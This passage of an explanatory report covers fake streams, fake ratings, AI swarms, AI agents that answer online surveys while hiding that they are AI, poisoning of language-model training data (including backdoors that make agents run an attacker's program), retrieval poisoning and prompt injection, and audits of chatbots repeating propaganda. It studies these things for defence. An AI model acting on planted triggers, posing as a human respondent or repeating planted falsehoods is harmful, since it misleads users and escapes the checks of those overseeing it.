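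Smith estimated that at the peak his accounts could play about 661,440 songs a day and earn over $1.2 million a year, Music Business Worldwide reports. That is about half a cent per play. Spread over 200,000 songs, those plays would come to only about three per song per day. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some US streaming royalties, noticed the fraud anyway. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026, and in October a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

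The French streaming service Deezer (2026) found that in some months of 2025 up to 85% of the plays of fully AI-generated music were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. It pays no royalties on the plays it catches. Unless Deezer's detector missed many AI songs, most of the fraudulent plays were of other music. AI music accounted for at most 3% of all plays, so fraudulent plays of it came to at most 0.03 × 0.85, or about 2.6% of all plays, which is at most about a third of the 8%. Deezer sells the detector, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

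### Ratings that the system distorts by itself

Even without fake ratings, a platform's data would still be distorted by preference pollution, in which a displayed prediction shifts the rating a person later gives toward it. When Adomavicius and colleagues raised the displayed prediction by one star, people's own ratings rose by about 0.35 stars. They found this effect with films, television shows, songs and jokes. It occurred even when people rated what they had just watched, so fading memory can't be the whole explanation. A prediction one star higher also made people willing to pay almost 20% more for a song, even after they had heard a sample.

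Suppose Dana would rate a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the recommender shows her a prediction of 4. She then rates it about 3.35. The recommender records an error of 0.65 stars instead of the true error of 1, so it looks more accurate than it is. It then trains on her 3.35. If it showed the next viewer with the same tastes a prediction of 3.35, that person's rating would be too high by 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.12. In this simple case, the error shrinks with each round, but with independent ratings it would have disappeared after the first.

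Attacks and preference pollution can add to each other. Adomavicius and colleagues report that seeing the average of other people's ratings shifts a person's own rating about as much as seeing a personalized prediction does. If this holds for restaurants, the ten fakes that raised the average by 0.3 stars would lead honest diners to rate the restaurant about 0.1 stars higher. These ratings would remain after the platform deleted the fakes, and they would contain nothing for a fraud detector to flag, because they come from real customers.

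One way to reduce the bias is to change how predicted ratings are displayed, or to hide them. Researchers tested seven displays, and none eliminated the bias, although graphics produced less of it than numbers. A list of recommended items without ratings had no detectable effect on what people later reported. Hiding the ratings therefore seems to prevent the bias, but it also removes information that helps people choose.

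### Manufactured agreement

Fake accounts can deceive people and a ranking system at the same time. Suppose an opponent of the bridge tax runs 30 accounts that all reply angrily to the post claiming the tax will double. The ranking formula counts the replies as engagement, so the feed shows the post to more residents. They see what appear to be 30 angry neighbours, and some of them join in. These genuine replies spread the post further. If the platform removes the 30 accounts a week later, the genuine replies remain, and so does the residents' impression of what the town thinks.

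Schroeder and colleagues call such an appearance of agreement "synthetic consensus", and argue that people update their opinions more on what their peers seem to believe than on evidence. Relying on peers is often sensible when they form their opinions independently. If 11 residents judge the tax separately and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If one person runs all 11 accounts, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single statement from that person.

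The paper, published in *Science* in January 2026, warns that AI could make fake crowds much more convincing. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easy to detect because they often posted near-copies of one message on a rigid schedule. A swarm could write every post differently, in the slang of each community, and test which versions attract engagement. Platforms may not try hard to stop swarms, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

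Schroeder and colleagues mostly describe harms that AI-run fake accounts could cause in future, and the one operation whose reach they report in numbers was run by people. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts to influence Americans. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the operation shows how expensive and slow human labour is, and that AI could overcome these limits. But if the 1% already agreed with the posts, more posts of the same kind would have changed little. An AI operation would then have to reach different people, and having more accounts does not guarantee that.

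Such an operation may also have aims besides changing opinions or turnout. The Russian campaign was partly meant to spread distrust. Some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop believing real ones and can dismiss their opponents as bots.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Surveys can show what people want without relying on their clicks, but survey answers may not come from people either. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys. It receives an invented identity, including an age, an income and a home state, and remembers its earlier answers to stay consistent. It types one key at a time and makes plausible spelling mistakes. In 6,000 trials of standard questions for catching inattentive respondents, it made ten errors. It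 also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, which could have exposed it as an AI.

A one-sentence instruction was enough to bias the agent's answers. Without one, the agent named China as the main military rival of the United States 86.3% of the time. When Westwood told it never to give answers that were negative towards China, the figure fell to 11.7%.

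Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election. Each fake answer would have cost five cents, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). So few would have been enough mainly because the race was close. The polls averaged about 1,600 people, so a lead of one percentage point was 16 people, and 17 fake answers would reverse it. Such a lead is well within the sampling error of about 2.5 points either way, so a careful reader would have treated the race as tied both before and after the attack. Moving the result outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake respondents.

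The agent would also have had to get into the polls. Pollsters often draw respondents from a panel of people who have signed up in advance. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel that checks devices and tracks each member's behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood did not release his code. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. The objection about panels is still fair, and Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be selected for the poll.

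Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common it is for AI agents to answer online surveys. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person, and kept the five that caught many agents and hardly any people. The best test detected typing that was unnaturally fast or even. Another used instructions in transparent text, which software reads and people don't see. They then ran the survey on seven online platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each.

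| Source of respondents | Share failing at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch's MTurk panel | 41.0% |

Some of those who failed were probably people who pasted in text. *LLM pollution* is the use of language models in tasks meant to measure human responses, whether the model helps a person answer or answers on its own. In a pilot study on Prolific, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. A platform with few artificial respondents can therefore still collect many answers that a chatbot helped to write.

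Zhang and colleagues also asked independent experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers did not know the tests. They never caught a seventh agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise against them, but that agent cost $6.23 per survey and the survey paid only $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are unlikely to be common. This is convincing for people who answer surveys to make money, but less convincing for a political attacker, who could supply 52 fake answers for about $324, plus the cost of getting the accounts onto the panel.

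Careless attacks are easier to spot. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in three weeks, and in the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334. They suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

Contaminated surveys could also distort experiments that recruit people online, including those on feeds and chatbots. If 10% of participants are agents that ignore the treatment, a true effect of 4 points will look like 3.6. Agents that answer as they think the researcher hopes could do more damage, by producing an effect where there is none. Westwood's agent correctly guessed the purpose of a classic political science experiment in 85% to 96% of cases, depending on which version it received.

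### More influence or only more content

AI has made fake material much cheaper to produce, but people have no more time for it than before. The music streaming service Deezer received about 60,000 fully AI-generated songs a day in January 2026. By October it received nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Yet Deezer estimated AI music's share of plays at 1% to 3% both times, and many of those plays came from fraudsters' software. Low quality does not seem to explain the small share, since 97% of people in a survey for Deezer could not tell AI songs from human ones.

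Deezer keeps AI songs out of its recommendations, so its figures show how little such music spreads without a ranking system's help. AI music may spread further on other services. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI song in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users believed they had none. One song is a low threshold, but the finding suggests that AI music reaches many listeners who don't know it.

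The political evidence described earlier supports the same conclusion as the plays on Deezer. None of the covert foreign campaigns in OpenAI's report spread widely, and the AI accounts that persuaded people on Reddit posted in a forum for debate.

Easily produced content has been more useful to attackers who don't need an audience than to those who do. Smith was paid by the play and needed his songs only to hide how many of the plays were his own, so nobody had to enjoy them. Fake respondents can similarly bias a poll without persuading anyone, as long as they are counted. The resulting royalty statement, star rating or poll result may then mislead people, who have more reason to trust it than a stranger's post.

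Researchers can study only detected campaigns, so this evidence may leave out successful ones. That is a serious gap for small, targeted campaigns, such as one aimed at a town's vote on a bridge. It is less likely to hide a campaign that changed opinion across a whole country, because that campaign would have had to reach millions of people without any of them tracing it.

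## Poisoning the training data of language models

An attacker can poison a language model's training data by planting false or crafted text, which has no effect until a developer trains a model on it. This makes data poisoning slower than faking plays or survey answers, which corrupt a total as soon as somebody counts them.

An opponent of the bridge tax is poisoning training data if he posts on hundreds of websites the false claim that the tax will double, hoping that a developer will collect the posts to train its next model. A model may learn the same error from town forums full of residents who sincerely believe the claim, but that data is biased rather than poisoned, because nobody planted it. Publishing a page for chatbots to fetch when Dana asks about the tax is retrieval poisoning, and hiding an instruction in that page telling the chatbot to recommend a no vote is prompt injection.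 Neither the page nor the instruction changes the model itself, whereas poisoned training data can affect the model's answers until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

### What attackers may want

According to the OECD, the US standards institute NIST sorts attacks on AI by whether they violate a system's availability, its integrity or people's privacy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025). Poisoning can violate availability by making a model worse at everything, or integrity by making it behave as the attacker wants on particular occasions.

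General damage depends on how much of the training text is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with otherwise identical models trained on clean text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that a model's prediction leaves open for the next word. The relative rise in perplexity approximately followed the formula

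Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share of the text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Smooth mathematical models of learning predict that a is 2, so that ten times the share does a hundred times the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples could explain this. In any case, an attacker who wants general damage has to supply more text as training sets grow.

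A targeted falsehood needs to change only the model's output on one subject, such as which of two car makers is more reliable. Anyone who asks about that subject may get the false answer, so someone may notice it.

A backdoor is harder to notice because the behaviour appears only with its trigger, which a developer's ordinary tests are unlikely to contain. The trigger can be an odd phrase or a topic. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models to be negative about one famous person and normal about everything else. In the most successful version for each model, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed the person were negative.

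### How a model learns a backdoor

If a certain kind of text always follows a certain phrase in the training data, the model predicts better by associating the two. From text without the phrase, the model learns to behave normally when the phrase is absent.

This ordinary text can matter a great deal. Suppose Dana feels ill whenever she eats rice with a new sauce, and she can't tell which is to blame. If she then eats plain rice for a week and feels fine, she will suspect the sauce, even though she hasn't tasted it again.

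Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) found something similar in language models. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers in response to requests that all contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that such lists can pass a habit on to another copy of the same model. Training a fresh copy on 5,000 of them had no visible effect. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, which were written without the German instruction and in response to requests with another name or no name. The copy now answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Equally long training on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change.

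A simple formula reproduces this pattern. The share of the habit that the model shows when it meets the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The number q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express how strongly training holds the model to its original responses to the task (writing lists) and to the trigger (the name). Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. Unrelated clean data has q = 0 and leaves L at 3%. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German did indeed disappear.

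So a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone may find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data. The evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models and from a simple image classifier. Nobody has yet tested whether the effect occurs in pretraining, where clean text is always plentiful. The formula also does not explain why enough poisoned examples can sometimes create a backdoor without any clean ones.

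### The 250-document result

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining up to that time in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. These documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

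The researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the resulting 24 combinations, 72 in total. They gave the models 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. A rise of 50 was enough to indicate a noticeable loss of quality.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model.

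| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The last column gives the number of documents an attacker would have needed if success depended on the percentage of poisoned data. Earlier research had assumed that attackers control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Few people could place so many, and larger models would require more. If a fixed number is enough, larger training sets offer no such protection. They may help the attacker, because collecting more pages creates more places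 to plant the same 250 documents.

Clean text dilutes this kind of poison very little, probably because it rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the association. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

Other experiments by Souly and colleagues showed the same pattern. They resumed training an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, even though the poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with a similar backdoor. The attack reached an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

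The number of poisoned examples needed still depends on the training method. When the researchers made GPT-3.5 Turbo learn in smaller steps, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. More were also needed when many of them appeared in the same batch. The figure of 250 therefore comes from one backdoor and one training method, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

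### Getting planted text into a training set

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would need a developer to collect the documents and fail to filter them out, and the model would have to retain what it learned from them through the later stages of training. For the attack to matter much, it would also have to make the model do something worse than produce gibberish.

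In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often planted text would get through collection and filtering. They considered comments posted automatically on ordinary websites, much as propagandists already spread messages to human readers. To avoid harming real sites, they worked with stored copies of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and replaced real comments in those copies with their own. They then ran the pages through the tools used to prepare Dolma 3, an open training set.

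Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters for language, quality and the like. The chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 of them into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Most attempts fail because the page has no comments. Where comments were possible, about 4% of attempts got through. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters were not reacting to the poison in particular.

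Making 190,000 attempts might not produce a backdoor, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them gibberish. Gibberish is also easier to remove than false claims. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and in a test by Graf and colleagues this step removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The 0.13% may also be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in a stored page. Companies that use other filters would get different results.

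Still, planted text can probably reach training sets in useful amounts, and a plausible false claim has a better chance than a crude attack.

### What later training removes

Fine-tuning after pretraining can weaken the effect of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on data that included text favouring one company or product over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. For models with 0.1% of their pretraining tokens poisoned, the table shows how much more often they preferred the favoured company or product than unpoisoned models did.

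| Parameters | Shift after pretraining, in percentage points | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. The test had only 20 questions for each pair of rivals, so the 2.6 points that remained in the largest model could easily be noise. These results are fairly reassuring about targeted falsehoods, although all these models are tiny by current standards.

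Souly and colleagues also nearly removed their language-switching backdoor by later training the model to answer German questions in English, the opposite of what the backdoor did. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot choose the opposite behaviour to train. Continued training on ordinary clean text weakened the backdoor much more slowly.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more harmful backdoor in agents, models that run commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models in three further stages without poisoned data: learning from example answers, learning from preferences between answers, and practising tasks by trial and error.

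The backdoor persisted through all three stages. In a model with 4 billion parameters, a trigger that occurred naturally in users' requests succeeded on 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate per attempt could be as low as about 8%. Even that rate is alarming for an agent that may encounter the trigger many times a day. A rare trigger that someone had to insert into text the agent read succeeded on 10.5% of prompts. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning.

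The harmful backdoor was much harder to plant than the one that produced gibberish, however. It took about half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the rare trigger succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts.

Hu and colleagues also found that the success rate for the naturally occurring trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% in their smallest model to 92.7% in their largest. The biases in Graf's study, by contrast, faded more in larger models. The results may differ because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations changes how a model answers ordinary questions but may leave its response to a particular trigger unchanged.

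Poisoning a leading model is thus possible in principle, but doing serious harm would probably take many more than 250 web pages. This estimate is uncertain mainly because leading models are far larger than any in these experiments. If harmful backdoors keep becoming more successful as models grow, the number of documents needed could be much lower.

### Defences and their costs

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly groups defences by whether they act before, during or after training.

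Before training, developers can keep provenance records of where each document came from and when. If someone later discovers an attack, the records help developers find the rest of the attacker's documents. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot text that appears suddenly. They also suggest removing comments or filtering them separately. The drawback is that a model would learn less from people like Dana, who write in public forums but don't own a website. The loss could be worst in languages with little text online, which an attacker could also flood most easily.

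Filters make an attack harder but don't rule it out. If an attack needs 250 documents and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned ones, the attacker has to get 2,500 into the data being filtered. If it catches 99%, the attacker needs 25,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly everything. That seems stricter than necessary against attackers with limited means, since 100 documents were too few in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, but it may be right against a government. Stricter filters also discard more good text. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of harmless documents would discard 10 million out of a billion. Harmful training data can also pass a filter when no single example in it looks harmful.

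Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in Graf's test, though it should hinder an attacker who posts the same text everywhere. The software compared whole documents, so it missed the same comment posted on different pages. Comparing smaller pieces of text might catch more, but it would take more computing and could also remove harmless repetition, such as quotations. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that mark where a batch of data came from, such as a distinctive template, so that these features cannot become triggers, but they have not tested this.

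After training, developers can search the model for triggers. To test this, Hughes and colleagues built about 800 models with backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their most successful method tried some 24,000 words and word pieces one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, and a real defender might not think of it. The search can also give false alarms. In one model, 97% of randomly chosen candidates caused the bad behaviour, so the real trigger did not stand out. Searching through single words does not help when the trigger is a topic, as with the famous person.

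*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers cannot perfectly hide a backdoor's trigger rule if they plant it only by labeling which poisoned examples should set off the backdoor. A defender can learn the rule through the same training that taught it to the model, given full access to the model and as many examples of triggered and normal inputs as the attacker used. The proof does not establish where the defender would get these examples. In practice, they may come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating an earlier attack.

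Pruning, which removes parts of a model, can damage a backdoor, but it also damages the rest of the model. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of a model's attention heads, the success rate of a backdoor that switched off refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the model also lost about a quarter of its score on a test of general knowledge. Extreme pruning made the problem worse for a backdoor that made answers hostile.

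Hu and colleagues prefer to check an agent's actions before they happen, for instance by confining the agent to a restricted part of the computer or asking a person to approve risky commands. These checks work whatever the trigger is, but they make the agent slower and less useful. They also would not stop a poisoned chatbot that only talks, such as one that disparages a particular bridge contractor whenever the name comes up.

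### Artists who poison their own work

Some artists use poisoning to protect their pictures from companies that train image generators on them without permission. Researchers at the University of Chicago released two free tools for doing this. Glaze, from 2023, slightly changes a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. Nightshade, from 2024, makes a model learn the wrong content, so a model trained on altered pictures of dogs might draw something more like a cat. Its developers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew for a particular word. So few can be enough because a training set may contain billions of pictures but relatively few for any one word.

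The Chicago researchers present Nightshade as a last resort against companies that ignore requests not to copy a site. They want to make training on unlicensed pictures so costly that companies prefer to pay for a licence. A company that respects such requests would never collect the altered pictures, which is a good answer to the charge that Nightshade is simply sabotage. The answer is weaker for academics and small developers who train on public collections that others assembled, because they may receive poisoned pictures without having ignored anyone's wishes.

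Researchers also disagree about whether the protection works. In 2025, another group presented LightShed, a program that detected pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could remove much of the alteration. The makers of Glaze and Nightshade have always warned that their tools may not withstand future methods. They can improve the tools, but an artist can't update a picture that a company has already copied. Anthropic thinks defenders have an advantage over attackers because attackers must act first, and in this case the artists act first, so the companies have the advantage.

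## Planting falsehoods where chatbots look for answers

Someone who wants to mislead voters next month cannot wait for a developer to train a new model on poisoned text, but can plant a web page for chatbots to fetch. Suppose Dana asks a chatbot how much the bridge tax would add to her bill. The chatbot produces its answer in five steps:

1. The model turns her question into search terms, such as the town's name and "bridge tax increase".
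2. A search engine returns a list of pages that match those terms.
3. The chatbot picks a few of the pages, and software extracts their text.
4. The model writes an answer from that text and from what it learned in training.
5. The chatbot attaches links to some of the pages.

An opponent of the tax can interfere at the second step by publishing pages that closely match the likely search terms. If the chatbot picks one of them, the false figure enters the model's input next to the true one. Say the chatbot uses five pages and the opponent has published a dozen. On a question about federal income tax, thousands of established pages would crowd his out. On a question about the bridge, there may be only the council's notice and one newspaper article, so three of the five pages could be his. The model may then give the false figure because it appears on most of the pages. The model's parameters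 have not changed, and if the search engine drops the dozen pages, the next answer will probably be right.

In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology compares planting falsehoods to giving the model a doctored reference room. A model is more likely to summarise a claim as a consensus if it appears many times, in tidy formats and apparently from many sources.

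The links in the last step are an unreliable record of the earlier steps. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. The researchers therefore had to infer its sources from the text of its answers.

### Poisoned pages, bulk propaganda and gaps in coverage

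The opponent's dozen pages are an example of retrieval poisoning. LLM grooming means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models learn it or cite it. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the network "almost certainly intended" to influence language models and reports finding its pages in the Common Crawl web archive.

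A data void is a topic on which few reliable pages exist, so unreliable ones dominate search results. It can form, and mislead a chatbot, without anyone intending it. If no reporter attends a council meeting, the only account online may be a resident's honest but mistaken post, and a chatbot may repeat the mistake.

Breaking news creates data voids that close within a day or two. On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers traced it to a Russia-linked group. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. There may not yet have been an authoritative rebuttal for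 the chatbots to find, and it isn't clear that the group meant to influence chatbots.

### What the audits found

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, drew wide attention to the Pravda network in March 2025. It tested ten leading chatbots, which repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. They debunked the claims 48% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and that it had counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they flagged it as disinformation. In their own audit, they asked each of four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and scored the 416 answers by hand.

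Larger audits followed. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) published an audit of four chatbots' answers to questions about the war in Ukraine. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for StratCom, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, covers four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. GDI tested two models on topics it chose because they were data voids. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest of these audits, in which software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

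| Audit | Answers | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Ten chatbots | Repeated a claim from the Pravda network | About 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 from four chatbots | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| | | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD | Four chatbots, five languages | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | Almost one-fifth |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 from four assistants | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
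| GDI | 128 from each of two models | Repeated a contested or false claim | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5), 71% (Mistral Large) |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos tested language models on 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an outlet under EU sanctions. Models such as Gemini cited the outlet's propaganda, including a claim that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). This shows that even a grotesque claim can get into an answer. But it is weak evidence of how often that happens to ordinary users, because every narrative tested came from the outlet itself.

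### Citing, repeating and endorsing

The results range from 4% to 71% partly because the audits counted different things. A chatbot can cite a propaganda site, repeat its claim, or endorse the claim as true, and it can do any of these without the others.

GDI asked Mistral's model eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Sometimes the model found no evidence that it had. Other times it attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, with or without a warning, or stated it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry but added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. Researchers who only count repeated claims would record Claude's answer and Mistral's flat "yes" as the same failure.

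GDI's results depend a good deal on whether one counts every answer that repeated the claim or only those that presented it as true. Claude and Mistral each repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers. Claude presented it as true in 28% of those, or about 20% of all its answers, while Mistral did so in 48%, or about 34% of all its answers.

Chatbots can cite propaganda sites without repeating their false claims. Of the 34 answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found a link to a Pravda site, only four used it to support a false claim. StratCom's 34.6% is also a count of citations, and the answers behind it were generally factual. Re:Baltica's *Which AI chatbots rely on Kremlin propaganda sources?* (2025) describes chatbots whose answers about Russian speakers in the Baltic states contained no propaganda messages, although their source lists included Kremlin-linked sites. A reader who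 follows those links still ends up on a propaganda site that the chatbot has in effect recommended.

Greene and Shapiro measured separately whether chatbots agreed with Kremlin narratives, presented Kremlin perspectives without correction, and cited Kremlin-linked sites. A different model did best on each measure, which a single overall ranking would have hidden. ChatGPT rarely agreed with the narratives, Claude almost always corrected the perspectives, and Gemini did not cite the sites. None of these audits measured whether readers believed the answers.

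### How the choice of questions determines the rate

Alyukov and colleagues asked three types of question, and the rates differ so much between types that the overall figure of 8% depends mainly on how many questions of each type they asked. Each question produced 32 answers.

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 | 0% |
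| Five taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 | 9% |
| Five on very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |

Auditors who asked only the broad questions would have found no problem, while those who asked only the specific ones would have found problems in one answer in eight.

In ISD's audit, the share of answers containing Russian state-attributed sources also depended on wording, rising from just over 10% for neutral questions to almost a quarter for questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views. Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from named sanctioned outlets, including RT and Sputnik. Three produced full summaries with links and quotes, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). This is a reasonable test of whether chatbots help people get round sanctions, but a user who asks for RT's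 news has not been misled about its source.

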